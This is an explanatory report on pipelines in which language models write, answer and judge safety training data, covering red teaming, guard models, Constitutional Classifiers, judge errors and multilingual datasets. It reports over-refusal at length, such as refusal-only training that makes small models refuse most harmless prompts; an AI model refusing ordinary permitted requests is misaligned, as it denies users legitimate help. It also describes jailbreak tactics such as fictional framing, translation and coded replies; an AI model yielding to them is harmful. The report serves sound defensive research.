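# Teacher, student and judge pipelines for generating safety training data with language models, and their failure modes

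## The three roles and where they came from

Safety training data is the set of examples from which a language model learns to refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. The simplest example is a prompt paired with the reply the model should give. Some examples have two replies, one marked as better, and others have only a text and a label such as "harmful" or "harmless". A few years ago, people wrote and labeled most of these examples. Language models now do much of that work, usually in three roles: a teacher writes the examples, a student learns from them, and a judge decides which examples to keep and how to label them.

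Cost was an early reason for the change. Developers pay people for red teaming, which means posing as a hostile user and trying to make the model misbehave. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, argued that this labour is expensive enough to limit both the number and variety of test cases. Two datasets from the AI company Anthropic show the difference in scale. The company released 38,961 red-team attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues started with 42,496 human-written attack prompts, had a model write another 140,335, and added 491,142 more model-written prompts for a second stage of training. They also wanted to save time by removing the need to collect new human labels whenever a developer changes the goal of training.

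Red teaming can also harm the people who do it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) reviews red-teamers' reports of persistent guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even though they know they are talking to a machine. Not all red-teamers suffer in this way, and participants in an Anthropic study felt positive about the task. Pendse and colleagues think red teaming still depends largely on people, because what counts as harm varies so much with context, and they do not conclude that models should take over.

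### One record from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that will not help burglars. The pipeline starts with a plain request, called a seed prompt. In this case, the user asks how to break into a neighbour's house. Many assistants already refuse that, so a student would learn little from it. The teacher rewrites the seed into a harder version that keeps the aim but changes the presentation, for instance by placing the request inside a piece of fiction. The teacher also writes a similar but harmless prompt, in which the user asks how to get into their own house because the front door lock has jammed.

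If the student goes along with the fiction and starts to explain the break-in, the judge reads the prompt and reply and labels the reply harmful. The developer then stores the disguised prompt with a better target answer, perhaps one that declines to describe the method and offers to write the scene without it. If the training method learns from comparisons, the record also keeps the student's reply, marked as one to avoid. The look-alike goes into the same dataset with a helpful answer about spare keys and locksmiths.

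Without the harmless look-alike, the student could do well in training by refusing anything that mentions locks. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a pipeline that pairs every risky example with a harmless one that shares its surface features. The judge has to distinguish the two, since a refusal is correct only for the risky one. *DACE* (2026) instructs the judge to score helpfulness instead of harm when the seed is harmless, so a refusal counts against the student.

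### Two arrangements under the same names

The three roles fit together in two different ways. In distillation, the teacher writes answers, the judge checks them and the student learns to imitate those that pass. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the idealised objective. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer y, the student's loss is −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the student would give that answer. The loss is smaller when this probability is higher, so training that lowers the loss makes the student write more like the teacher. The judge only accepts or rejects answers, and rejected answers contribute nothing to the loss, so the student never sees an example of what it does wrong.

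*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) is a simple example of all three roles. The teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, wrote refusals to about 28,000 prompts in several languages. Three smaller open models, the students, trained on those refusals, and GPT-4o then judged them on a separate set of 3,150 prompts.

In the adversarial arrangement, models compete instead of one imitating another. An attacker writes prompts, a defender replies and an evaluator scores the reply. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this the mainstream paradigm for safety training in *TriPlay-RL*. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes its use on an open-weight model with over a trillion parameters. People wrote seed prompts by hand to cover risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. An attack model then produced disguised versions over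 several iterations, a target model answered them, and a judge model applied a rubric and returned a label of success or failure. Where such a verdict also serves as the reward, a judge's mistake both lets a bad example through and rewards one of the competing models for the wrong behavior.

A "teacher" may be a model to copy or an opponent to beat, and some papers use the word in other ways. In *HarmAug* (2024), the teacher is a labeller, a large classifier whose harm scores a smaller classifier learns to reproduce. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), the teacher is the model responding to the plain harmful request, while the student sees the same request in disguise and must learn to give the same refusal.

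In the rest of this report, the teacher is the model that writes training examples, whether attack prompts, harmless prompts, target answers or all of these. A model that only labels, filters or scores is a judge, even if its developers call it something else. When the teacher is rewarded for making the student fail, the teacher is called the "attacker" and the student the "defender".

### Guard models and the two basic measures

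Many judges are guard models, which classify prompts or replies as harmful or harmless. *HarmAug* formally defines one as a function that takes a prompt and a reply and returns the probability that the pair is harmful. Developers use guard models to score attacks before release and to block harmful replies in the finished product. A guard model can also be the student. *BARRED* (2026), for example, aims to train one entirely on model-written data, starting from a written policy and a few unlabelled examples.

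The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that draw a reply judged harmful. The rate depends on who wrote the attacks and who judged the replies.

Over-refusal, the opposite failure, is refusing harmless requests, usually because they look like harmful ones. A common test, XSTest, contains 250 harmless prompts of this kind, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

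Neither number is informative alone, since an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would, as Bai and colleagues remark, be harmless but completely useless. Lee and colleagues report results close to that case for a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. They compared several kinds of safety training, including DirectRefusal, which trains on refusals without reasoning, and SafeChain, which uses safe answers with reasoning from a larger model.

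| Training | Harmful replies on StrongReject, an attack test | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 66.45% | 5.20% |
| DirectRefusal | 11.82% | 83.60% |
| SafeChain | 72.84% | 0.00% |
| ThinkSafe | 33.87% | 6.40% |

DirectRefusal has the best score in the middle column by a wide margin. SafeChain has a perfect score in the last column, but it left the model slightly more harmful on this test than no training.

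Combining the two failures into one score does not help much. Lee and colleagues average three harm tests with XSTest. For the larger Qwen3-1.7B, the initial model averages 35.27% and refuses 1.2% of harmless prompts, while DirectRefusal averages 35.41% and refuses 61.6% of them. The "safety accuracy" in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) has a similar weakness. It counts correct refusals and correct answers together over 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, so a student that refused everything would still score 50%. That study also tracks the two refusal rates separately, which is safer.

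### From testing to training

Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had built most of this pipeline by early 2022. They tested a chatbot based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and also used Gopher to write the test questions. Given a one-line prompt that began a numbered list of questions to ask someone, Gopher generated half a million distinct questions. The chatbot answered them all, and a smaller classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

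The team then rewarded the question-writing model for drawing offensive replies. The success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because training had mostly narrowed the model to one successful approach, asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. About 36% of the questions written by paid human attackers were offensive in themselves, compared with 2.3% of those from the simple prompt and at most 19% of those from the rewarded models. Perez and colleagues took this as a sign that human and automatic testing find different faults. They also warned that classifiers of harmful text are often wrong, and that where false alarms are common, a flagged reply should be treated only as a candidate for further checking.

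This setup had a teacher and a judge but no student. Perez and colleagues suggested that developers might train the target on its failures, or even train the attacker and target together, but left both to future work.

Bai and colleagues did train on model-written material, though more to replace human labels of harm than to find new attacks. In the first stage, a model trained only for helpfulness answers an attack prompt, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. One of their examples is close to the burglary record. A user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a made-up app. The critique is that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and the revision advises against it. The prompt and the revision form a training example, and a fresh model learns from many thousands of these.

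In the second stage, a model reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the less harmful one under a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen. The team trained a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward for the student. People still wrote the principles and some of the attack prompts, and they provided all of the helpfulness labels but none of the harm labels. Crowdworkers nevertheless found the resulting assistant less harmful than ones trained with human harm labels. It was also less evasive than its predecessors, which had learned to dodge sensitive questions because earlier crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies. With too much training, however, it began to add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to most attack prompts.

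The vocabulary had not settled by 2023. In *Student-Teacher Prompting for Red Teaming to Improve Guardrails*, Revilla Llaca, Leskoschek and colleagues used "teacher" to mean a warning rather than a model. They placed the warning at the start of a conversation with the chatbot Vicuna-13B, to tell it that the user might try to mislead it. The researchers wrote 180 attacks by hand, all of which had drawn harmful replies without a warning, and judged the new replies themselves. The replies were harmless 48.54% of the time after a general warning, 54.39% after a warning about the specific kind of harm, and 47.95% after one that described the attack technique.

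A warning of a sentence or two therefore stopped about half of the attacks, but it did not change the model, so the effect would not carry over to the next conversation. The differences between the three warnings are small for a set of this size. Revilla Llaca and colleagues noted that judging the replies by hand had limited the study and could expose the assessors to harmful content, and they called for other language models to generate the data and classify the replies.

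*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) put all three roles into a repeating loop, as a system called MART had done in 2023. Its attacker and defender both began as Llama-3-8B, a model without safety training. Each round started with 5,000 seed prompts. The attacker wrote five attacks from each prompt, the defender gave five replies to each attack, and a guard model, Llama Guard 2, labelled all 125,000 results. Training on pairs picked from these results then pushed the attacker towards attacks that had worked over attacks that had not, and the defender towards its safe replies over its harmful replies to the same prompt.

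After three rounds, the attack success rate on a fixed test set had fallen from 62.2% to 7.0%. The comparison within each pair seems to have mattered a good deal. When Diao and colleagues trained the defender on the first round's data by imitation alone, the rate rose to 67.9%, whereas training on pairs lowered it to 21.35%.

The 7% failure rate applies only to the fixed test set. The finished defender failed 3.12% of the time against the first attacker, but 73.97% of the time against the attacker that had trained through all three rounds. Diao and colleagues also checked for over-refusal, using XSTest and 300 harmless look-alikes that human experts had written in the style of the attacks. Wrong refusals stayed level on XSTest and fell on the look-alikes. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which people had red-teamed extensively, did slightly better on the fixed attacks, failing 5.5% of the time,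 but it wrongly refused a large share of the look-alikes.

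## How the teacher writes attacks, harmless look-alikes and answers

Perez and colleagues' one-line instruction let the model choose the topics. Developers who want to choose the topics themselves can write a policy first and have the teacher work through it category by category.

### From a policy to a set of prompts

The policy, which some developers call a constitution, sets out in ordinary language what users may and may not ask for. A teacher given only a broad heading such as "violence" keeps returning to a few typical examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware on two open guard models, gives this as a reason to divide the policy very finely. Earlier open guard models used roughly 9 to 14 categories, whereas Astroware's policy has 2,940 subtopics. Arson, for example, has its own entry under violence.

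The teacher then writes seed prompts for each subtopic. It might phrase them all as direct questions, so Astroware also specifies the kind of interaction (such as a direct request, a role-play or a hypothetical), the depth of detail and the format. These options form a grid for each subtopic, so the developers can see which combinations still have no prompts.

Model-written prompts also tend to be tidy and grammatical, while real users write fragments and slang. A student trained only on tidy prompts may learn to recognise the teacher's style instead of the harm. Astroware therefore shows the teacher a real prompt from a public dataset each time and asks it to match the length, tone and vocabulary. The teacher's prompts still came out longer than requested, so the developers asked for shorter lengths more often.

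The teacher then rewrites the prompts, either by changing the tactic, such as adding a claim of authority, or by translating them into another language. Ordinary software can handle many format changes, such as putting the prompt in a table, at almost no cost. Rewriting multiplies the data quickly, but if only the harmful prompts contain role-play, the student may learn that role-play is harmful. Astroware applies the same disguises to harmful and harmless prompts for this reason. An early version translated only the harmful prompts, and the classifier then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

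Harmless look-alikes are legitimate requests that share vocabulary with harmful ones. For arson, *HaloGuard 1.0* lists words that appear in both kinds of request, such as "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the legitimate uses closest to the harmful ones, such as fire investigation. The teacher writes the harmful prompt and its look-alike in a single call, so they share a topic and style but differ in what the user wants to do.

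Look-alikes make it harder to remove duplicates, because a good look-alike is nearly a duplicate of its harmful partner. Deleting exact copies is safe, but a filter that deleted every prompt with a close neighbour would destroy the pairs. The filter therefore has to compare prompts only with others of the same label, or skip known pairs. Astroware lists deduplication as a step without describing its method. It also limits repetition by allowing at most eight records per subtopic in each language other than English. Neither measure guarantees variety, because distinct prompts can still use the same few ideas.

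Finally, the developer divides the records into training and test sets. A random division could put a disguised burglary prompt in the training set and its French translation in the test set, and the student could then do well by remembering the topic. Astroware prevents such leaks by using a fixed rule to assign everything made from one seed, including the look-alike, the rewrites and all the translations, to the same set. But both sets come from the same policy and the same teachers, so a high test score is weak evidence of how well the student will handle prompts from real users.

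### Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a pipeline of this kind at Anthropic to defend against universal jailbreaks, attack strategies that work on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. Their students are two guard models, one that checks the user's prompt and one that checks the assistant's reply as it appears and can cut it off partway.

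The harmful part of the constitution for chemical weapons covers activities such as acquiring, producing and dispersing the most dangerous chemicals. The harmless part is much longer and includes school chemistry, cleaning products, everyday requests such as a workout plan, and even crimes such as counterfeiting money. These crimes count as harmless because the classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons.

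The teacher is a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse them. An ordinary assistant would refuse much of this work. The teacher writes queries for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless replies to them. It still sometimes refuses, and a refusal labelled as a harmful reply would give the student a wrong example, so another model filters out refusals. The team then varies the queries and replies through translation, paraphrase and known types of jailbreak, often in combination. Using more of these transformations generally made the classifiers more robust, as did using more training data.

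Sharma and colleagues also asked a helpful-only model to invent new attacks, including long ones that unfold over several turns. Many of these attacks led to harmful replies that did not answer the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The team began comparing each reply with a helpful-only model's answer to the plain question, and kept the attack only if the two overlapped enough. It balanced the attacks it kept with nearly as many harmless questions on the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and harmless questions together made up less than 2% of the training data.

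That small addition improved the classifiers in an earlier prototype. The team left it out for the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the harmless questions were so close to the harmful categories that they made the labels noisy. A look-alike can evidently be too close to harmful content to be useful, at least when the policy is unclear about whether it counts as harmful.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's own chat service, which made it unusable as a product. The chemical-weapons version, which had a much larger harmless constitution and recalibrated thresholds, raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38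 percentage points. It refused over 95% of a set of attacks that used techniques absent from its training, compared with 14% for the assistant alone. It still wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but only 1.5% of those in the easier MMLU.

Sharma and colleagues tested what the harmless constitution contributes by retraining the classifiers without the data generated from it, while keeping a fixed pool of ordinary harmless conversations. Including the harmless-constitution data improved robustness by over 40%. The benefit appeared in robustness rather than in false positives because the team chooses each classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks, to keep false positives on harmless test prompts below a limit. If a classifier confuses harmless chemistry with weapons, the team has to raise the threshold to stay within the limit,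 and more attacks get through. The experiment does not show how far false positives would have risen without this data at a fixed threshold.

The team also removed the harmless categories one group at a time. Performance fell when the team left out harmless chemistry, non-chemical crimes or everyday topics, so topics less similar to the harmful ones helped too. The drop was clearest for the classifier that reads replies, and no one group mattered most for both classifiers. In preliminary work, the team also reduced false positives by finding topics that one version wrongly blocked, adding them to the harmless constitution and retraining.

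*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed how the classifiers work together much more than it changed their training data. Attackers had learned to scatter a harmful request through a long prompt, or to have the assistant reply in a kind of code that looked harmless on its own. The new system reads the reply together with the prompt, and the team found that its existing prompt classifiers could do this without special training. To save computation, a lightweight screen checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final version, the screen is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the assistant's internal activations.

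The final system costs about 3.5% as much to run as the team's version of the older design. Attackers found 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts against it, compared with 0.019 for the older design, although the lower figure rests on a single weakness in about 198,000 attempts. It refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.073% for the team's version of the older design. Most of the improvement over the 0.38% from 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues use for comparison, therefore came before the new architecture.

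The training data still came from the 2025 pipeline, with a constitution that covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones. The team trained the probe on about a quarter of the data and found that more did not help. It also replaced the pipeline's yes-or-no labels with graded scores from another classifier, but the original labels worked about as well. Better data can therefore explain little of the gain, though newer underlying models may explain some. Cunningham and colleagues leave improvements to the data, including synthetic examples that target the boundary between harmful and harmless, for future work.

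### HaloGuard 1.0

Astroware designed its two guard models, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, around that boundary. They read only the user's prompt. The policy covers 29 harmful areas, from chemical weapons to copyright infringement, and 17 ordinary ones, such as education and programming. *HaloGuard 1.0* divides the resulting data as follows.

| Group | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
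| Harmless, near a boundary | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Ordinary harmless | 216,137 | 17.2% |
| Total | 1,259,451 | 100% |

The boundary group is the largest because Astroware thinks broad harmless data, such as recipes and essays, can correct only some false positives. A guard model may block an everyday request because it has seen too much harmful material and too little ordinary conversation, and broad data can correct that. It may also block a security engineer's question about malware because the question uses the same words as an attack. Broad data will not fix this, and the developer cannot exclude those words from the harmless data because the engineer has to use them. The student therefore needs legitimate examples for each harmful topic. Some are the matched look-alikes, which approach the topic from a legal, historical, clinical or similar angle. Others come from separate lists of harmless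 uses, such as violent figures of speech ("kill it in the market").

Too much harmless data can also make a model miss harmful prompts. In an earlier Astroware mix, translated harmless records grew to about two thirds of the pool, and the model caught fewer harmful prompts in English. Astroware then set target shares close to those in the table. Its main results don't include a model trained with fewer boundary records, so the case for making them nearly half the data rests on the reasoning above and, indirectly, on Anthropic's experiment with the harmless constitution.

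Boundary records are also the easiest to get wrong. If one contains working instructions, the student learns that harmful content is acceptable, and if it is too general it teaches nothing about where the boundary lies. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes six quality gates:

- a check that each label matches the content and its category
- a check that rejects or rewrites harmless records containing usable instructions
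- filters for refusals that the teacher wrote in place of a prompt
- filters for empty or malformed prompts
- a judge that compares each record with the policy and rewrites those that have drifted
- logs of rejected and rewritten records, along with a test that flags a label if a model cannot justify it

When a model refused to translate a harmful prompt, it sometimes wrote the refusal in the target language. One refusal in Swahili got past an English keyword filter and entered the data labelled as harmless, so Astroware now compares the meaning of each translation with a bank of typical refusals. Astroware also uses a model to check whether each translation keeps the harmful intent of the original. In a trial on Amharic, this model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate, so Astroware switched the check off for Amharic and some other African languages.

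On seven public tests of prompt classification, the smaller HaloGuard model reached an average F1 score of 90.9. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of harmful prompts that the model catches. PolyGuard-Qwen, the best earlier open model in the comparison, scored 87.0 with 7 billion parameters. The smaller HaloGuard model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The larger one averaged about 92, but the report gives inconsistent error rates for it. In one place it lists 7.7% missed and 4.7% wrongly flagged, and in another 9.6% and 3.5%.

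The student's lead over other models was widest on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. The teacher had imitated real prompts from the training portions of both datasets, so the student may have benefited from training on prompts in a similar style, even though it never saw the test prompts. Some earlier models did better than the student on two of the other tests, Aegis and HarmBench.

Astroware also reviewed 1,420 of its models' apparent errors and concluded that the benchmark labels were wrong for 77% of the missed harmful prompts and 3% of the false positives. Correcting those labels cuts the smaller model's miss rate to 3.1%. Some of the corrections are easy to accept. For example, one benchmark had marked a request for a joke about men as harmful. But the reviewers applied Astroware's own policy, the same one the models learned, which favours the models.

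The models do much worse in some other languages. On Astroware's multilingual test, the smaller model wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English. The report's figures do not support its explanation, which attributes these errors to a small share of harmful records in those languages. The share is even smaller for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the model wrongly flagged only 22.5% of harmless prompts. The Indic data also has the largest share of boundary records of any group, at 55.4%, so adding more of them is not enough by itself. The quality of the translated pairs may matter more.

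### What kind of answer to write

A guard model is trained to output only a label, perhaps with a category, but an assistant has to learn a whole reply, and the teacher can write several kinds. The number of model calls and the amount of text roughly indicate how much compute each kind takes.

A bare refusal is the easiest answer to produce, since one sentence can serve for every harmful prompt and the developer hardly needs a teacher. But it gives the student no information about why it should refuse, which may partly explain why DirectRefusal, the refusal-only training in the comparison by Lee and colleagues, led to so much over-refusal.

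The next kind of answer declines the harmful part of the request and helps with a safe aim, like the target answer in the burglary example. For each prompt, the teacher has to guess what the user might legitimately want and write a new answer. A person or a system then has to check that the help is not itself harmful. The method of Bai and colleagues requires at least a draft, a critique and a revision for each such answer.

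*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the manner of refusal can matter. It compares a new training method for models that read both images and text with AdaShield, a prompt that tells the model to answer "I am sorry" when it detects harmful content. On Qwen3-VL-8B, average attack success rates were nearly the same, 14.2% with the new method and 14.5% with AdaShield. But the new method's refusals explained the risk and suggested alternatives, and it scored 0.50 on a measure of how constructive the replies were, against 0.04 for AdaShield. AdaShield also refused 24.8% of harmless questions, compared with 2.6% for the new method. Since AdaShield involves no training, this is evidence about bare refusals as replies and only indirectly about their value as training data.

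An answer can also begin with reasoning about whether the request is harmful. This kind of answer usually takes the most compute to generate, since the reasoning may be much longer than the refusal it leads to. Sharma and colleagues found that a guard model that reasoned before classifying wrote about 230 to 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, compared with one token for a verdict alone. The reasoning also needs checking, because a bad argument can still lead to a correct refusal. A student that has learned to reason first also needs the extra compute every time someone uses it.

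### Does a stronger teacher write better data?

Yang and colleagues began with the seemingly natural assumption that the teacher should be the most capable model available. Their training data is unusual because it contains no attacks or refusals. The teacher turns abstracts of AI safety papers into descriptions of threatening scenes, which an image generator then draws. The teacher also writes answers to neutral questions about the pictures, such as what they show. Training on many threatening scenes is meant to make the student more cautious in general.

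The pipeline was run with four teachers, each of which supplied 60 images and about 360 questions with answers. The student was always Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the test was FigStep, a set of attacks that place harmful text inside an image.

| Teacher | Attack success rate after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.8% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 28.8% |

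GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the four teachers in general ability, produced the safest student by a wide margin. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its image descriptions, which were short and concrete, with details such as dark lighting and surveillance cameras, and which the image generator followed closely. GPT-5's descriptions were more abstract, Claude's mixed threatening elements with reassuring ones, and Gemini's included too much detail. The explanation is plausible, but each teacher wrote both the descriptions and the answers, and the experiment did not separate their effects. It also used only one image generator, and another might have handled the longer descriptions better.

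The ten-point gap between teachers is probably too large to be mainly due to chance. In a separate experiment, the team trained the same student on twelve different styles of image, 50 at a time, and the attack success rate varied by only 2.5 points, from 11.2% to 13.7%.

The result is still narrow because it comes from one student and one test, and writing descriptions for an image generator is a different skill from writing attacks or refusals in text. GPT-4o judged all the replies and belongs to the same family as the winning teacher, so a preference for related models could have contributed. GPT-5 is also an OpenAI model but had no such advantage over Claude, which suggests that any preference was not simply for OpenAI's models.

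The other pipelines also choose teachers for reasons besides general strength. Anthropic needed a model that would not refuse to write harmful text. Astroware assigned its translations to four different models, according to how well each handled a group of languages and, for the African languages, how readily it translated sensitive material. Some ability is still necessary, since one of the models Astroware tried fell into repetitive loops in over a quarter of its Yoruba translations. A developer can compare teachers on a small sample before generating a full dataset. Yang and colleagues saw large differences with only 60 images per teacher.

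## How the judge labels and filters examples

Even a well-chosen teacher writes some bad examples. A request meant to disguise a burglary may end up not involving burglary at all, and a supposedly harmless look-alike may explain how to open a neighbour's lock. The judge has to catch these mistakes and also label the student's replies. It often outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", a label that combines the answers to several questions. How each answer should be used depends on what the teacher was supposed to write.

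### The judge's questions

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the prompt harmful? | An attack stays in the harmful class. A failed look-alike moves there or leaves the dataset. | A look-alike stays in the harmless class. A failed attack moves there or leaves the dataset. |
| Did the rewrite keep the seed's intent? | The prompt goes on to the student. | The developer repairs or discards it. |
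| Is the reply harmful? | The attack has succeeded, and the reply can serve as one to avoid. | The reply may become a target answer if it passes the other checks. |
| Is the reply a refusal? | This is correct for a harmful prompt and an over-refusal for a harmless one. | The judge has to check what the reply offers instead. |
| Is the reply useful? | A harmless reply can become a target answer. | The developer rewrites or discards it, unless a plain refusal is enough. |

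The judge needs a separate question about intent because a rewritten prompt can draw a harmful reply that no longer answers the seed prompt. Many of the model-invented attacks in Anthropic's work had this problem.

The judge should also label harm and refusal separately. A reply may open with an apology and then give the harmful instructions, or it may be gibberish, which is neither harmful nor a refusal. The judge prompt in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) defines refusals and incoherent and repetitive replies as safe. That is reasonable for measuring how often a model produces harmful replies, but a developer who used the same label to choose target answers could train the student on gibberish.

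In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), another judge settles disagreements between the first judges. It labels separately whether a reply contains a refusal and whether it contains an answer, so a reply can have both labels. It does not see the original prompt, so the developer has to combine its labels with the prompt's label to determine whether a refusal was correct.

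### Four forms of verdict

The simplest label is a single overall verdict. The judge in *When Safety Speaks a Language* outputs one word, YES for harmless or NO for harmful. A developer can process millions of these verdicts, but they come without reasons, and the judge has to weigh all the considerations by itself.

A numeric score keeps more information than a safe-or-unsafe label. *Jagged Judges* (2026) turns one safety policy into both a safe-or-unsafe choice and a five-point scale, where 2 means the reply raises minor concerns and 4 means it is clearly harmful, even with disclaimers. The developer sets a threshold on the scale and can move it later without rerunning the judge. For example, target answers might need a score of 1, while only a 4 or 5 counts as a successful attack.

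A judge's score may not mean the same thing in every subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. The alignment judge in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) scores replies from 0 to 100, but returns a separate label for refusals and computer code, which have no natural place on the scale. Another judge scores coherence.

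The judge can answer a list of yes-or-no questions about each example, and ordinary code then combines the answers. The code might keep an attack only if it is harmful, coherent, in the right language and faithful to the seed. The developer can then see which check failed, which a single overall verdict would not show. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) applies such a rule to synthetic rollouts of AI agents at work and keeps 2,871 of 4,413. Incorrect or incomplete work accounted for 895 failures, and access to protected files for 129.

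When every answer must be yes, the judge's mistakes add up. If each of five checks wrongly fails 3% of good examples, and the mistakes are independent, the rule discards 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, of the good examples.

The fourth form is a majority vote of several judges, on either the overall verdict or each criterion. Voting works best when the judges make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The effective number of independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges provided about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would provide more than about 2.6.

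The best single judge roughly tied with the panel on one of Kohli's three language datasets and beat it on the other two, by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. These were not safety tasks, and people disagree on many of the questions, so the results may not apply to safety labeling. A developer also needs reliable labels to find out which judge is best. Without them, a panel vote still gives some protection against one unusually bad judge.

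### Reversed verdicts in a multilingual dataset

In *How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026), Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag described how an overall verdict had failed in their pipeline for building MSafeTemp, a collection of safety prompts in up to 60 languages. For training data, they started with 2,500 harmful English prompts from the public dataset WildGuardMix and held back 500 of them for testing. They used another 200 prompts, from HarmBench, only for evaluation.

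Models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, so the pipeline first replaces the few words that make a prompt harmful with labelled slots, such as "illegal activity". It translates this template, then fills the slots with harmful, harmless or locally specific words. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT wrote and translated the material, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B judged it. A related OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, later judged the students' replies.

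A variant written to be harmful had to actually be harmful to pass, because a harmless one was useless as an attack. In earlier versions of the pipeline, a safety-tuned judge sometimes described a variant as harmful in its reasoning and then rejected it. These reversals caused most of the early rejections. A likely reason is that passing a variant meant approving a harmful prompt, which conflicts with safety training. Anyone who looked only at the verdicts could have concluded that the teacher was writing weak attacks.

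Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the judge's overall verdict with a separate true-or-false answer on each criterion, and code combines the answers. The judge's output therefore no longer depends on whether it treats harmfulness as a success or a failure. For a finished harmful variant, the criteria are harmfulness, language quality, coherence and whether the variant keeps the original framing.

The other failure was a grammar check by a language model. In an audit of the German data, most of its flags were false, and it sometimes introduced new errors. The team removed the check and had the generator produce the correct word forms while writing. Astroware's translation check for Amharic had also failed by rejecting good text.

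In the finished pipeline, the final judge rejects only about 1% of the harmful variants. Harmless ones are harder to write, and the judge accepts 52% of those based on WildGuardMix and 61% of those based on HarmBench. It sorts the candidates into four classes:

- direct, which a model can safely answer in full
- bounded, which has a legitimate use but where a full answer would reveal harmful detail
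- toxic
- rejected for quality

For a bounded prompt, a careful partial answer is best, but a refusal is not clearly wrong. The team therefore trains on both direct and bounded prompts but measures over-refusal only on the direct ones.

A low rejection rate does not show that the labels are right. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers gave 600 judgments across 11 languages. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. When they disagreed with a "harmless" label, it was often because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful to them. Some of the measured over-refusals may therefore be reasonable refusals.

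The team trained several models on refusals to the harmful prompts and answers to the harmless ones, mixed with general instruction data. They trained each model first by imitation, then on pairs of the student's own replies. The table shows results for four models that were already instruction-tuned, averaged over the 60 languages of the HarmBench set.

| Student | Attack success: before | After imitation | After pairs | Over-refusal: before | After imitation | After pairs |
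|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

All four students ended up safer, but Olmo refused about seven times as many harmless prompts as before. Mathematical ability also fell. Llama's score on the GSM8K test, for example, dropped from 84.0% to 68.5%. The safety gains extended to languages missing from the training data. Apertus-8B's attack success rate on translated prompts fell from 11.0% to 2.3% in 16 such languages, and from 10.2% to 1.1% in the languages it had trained on.

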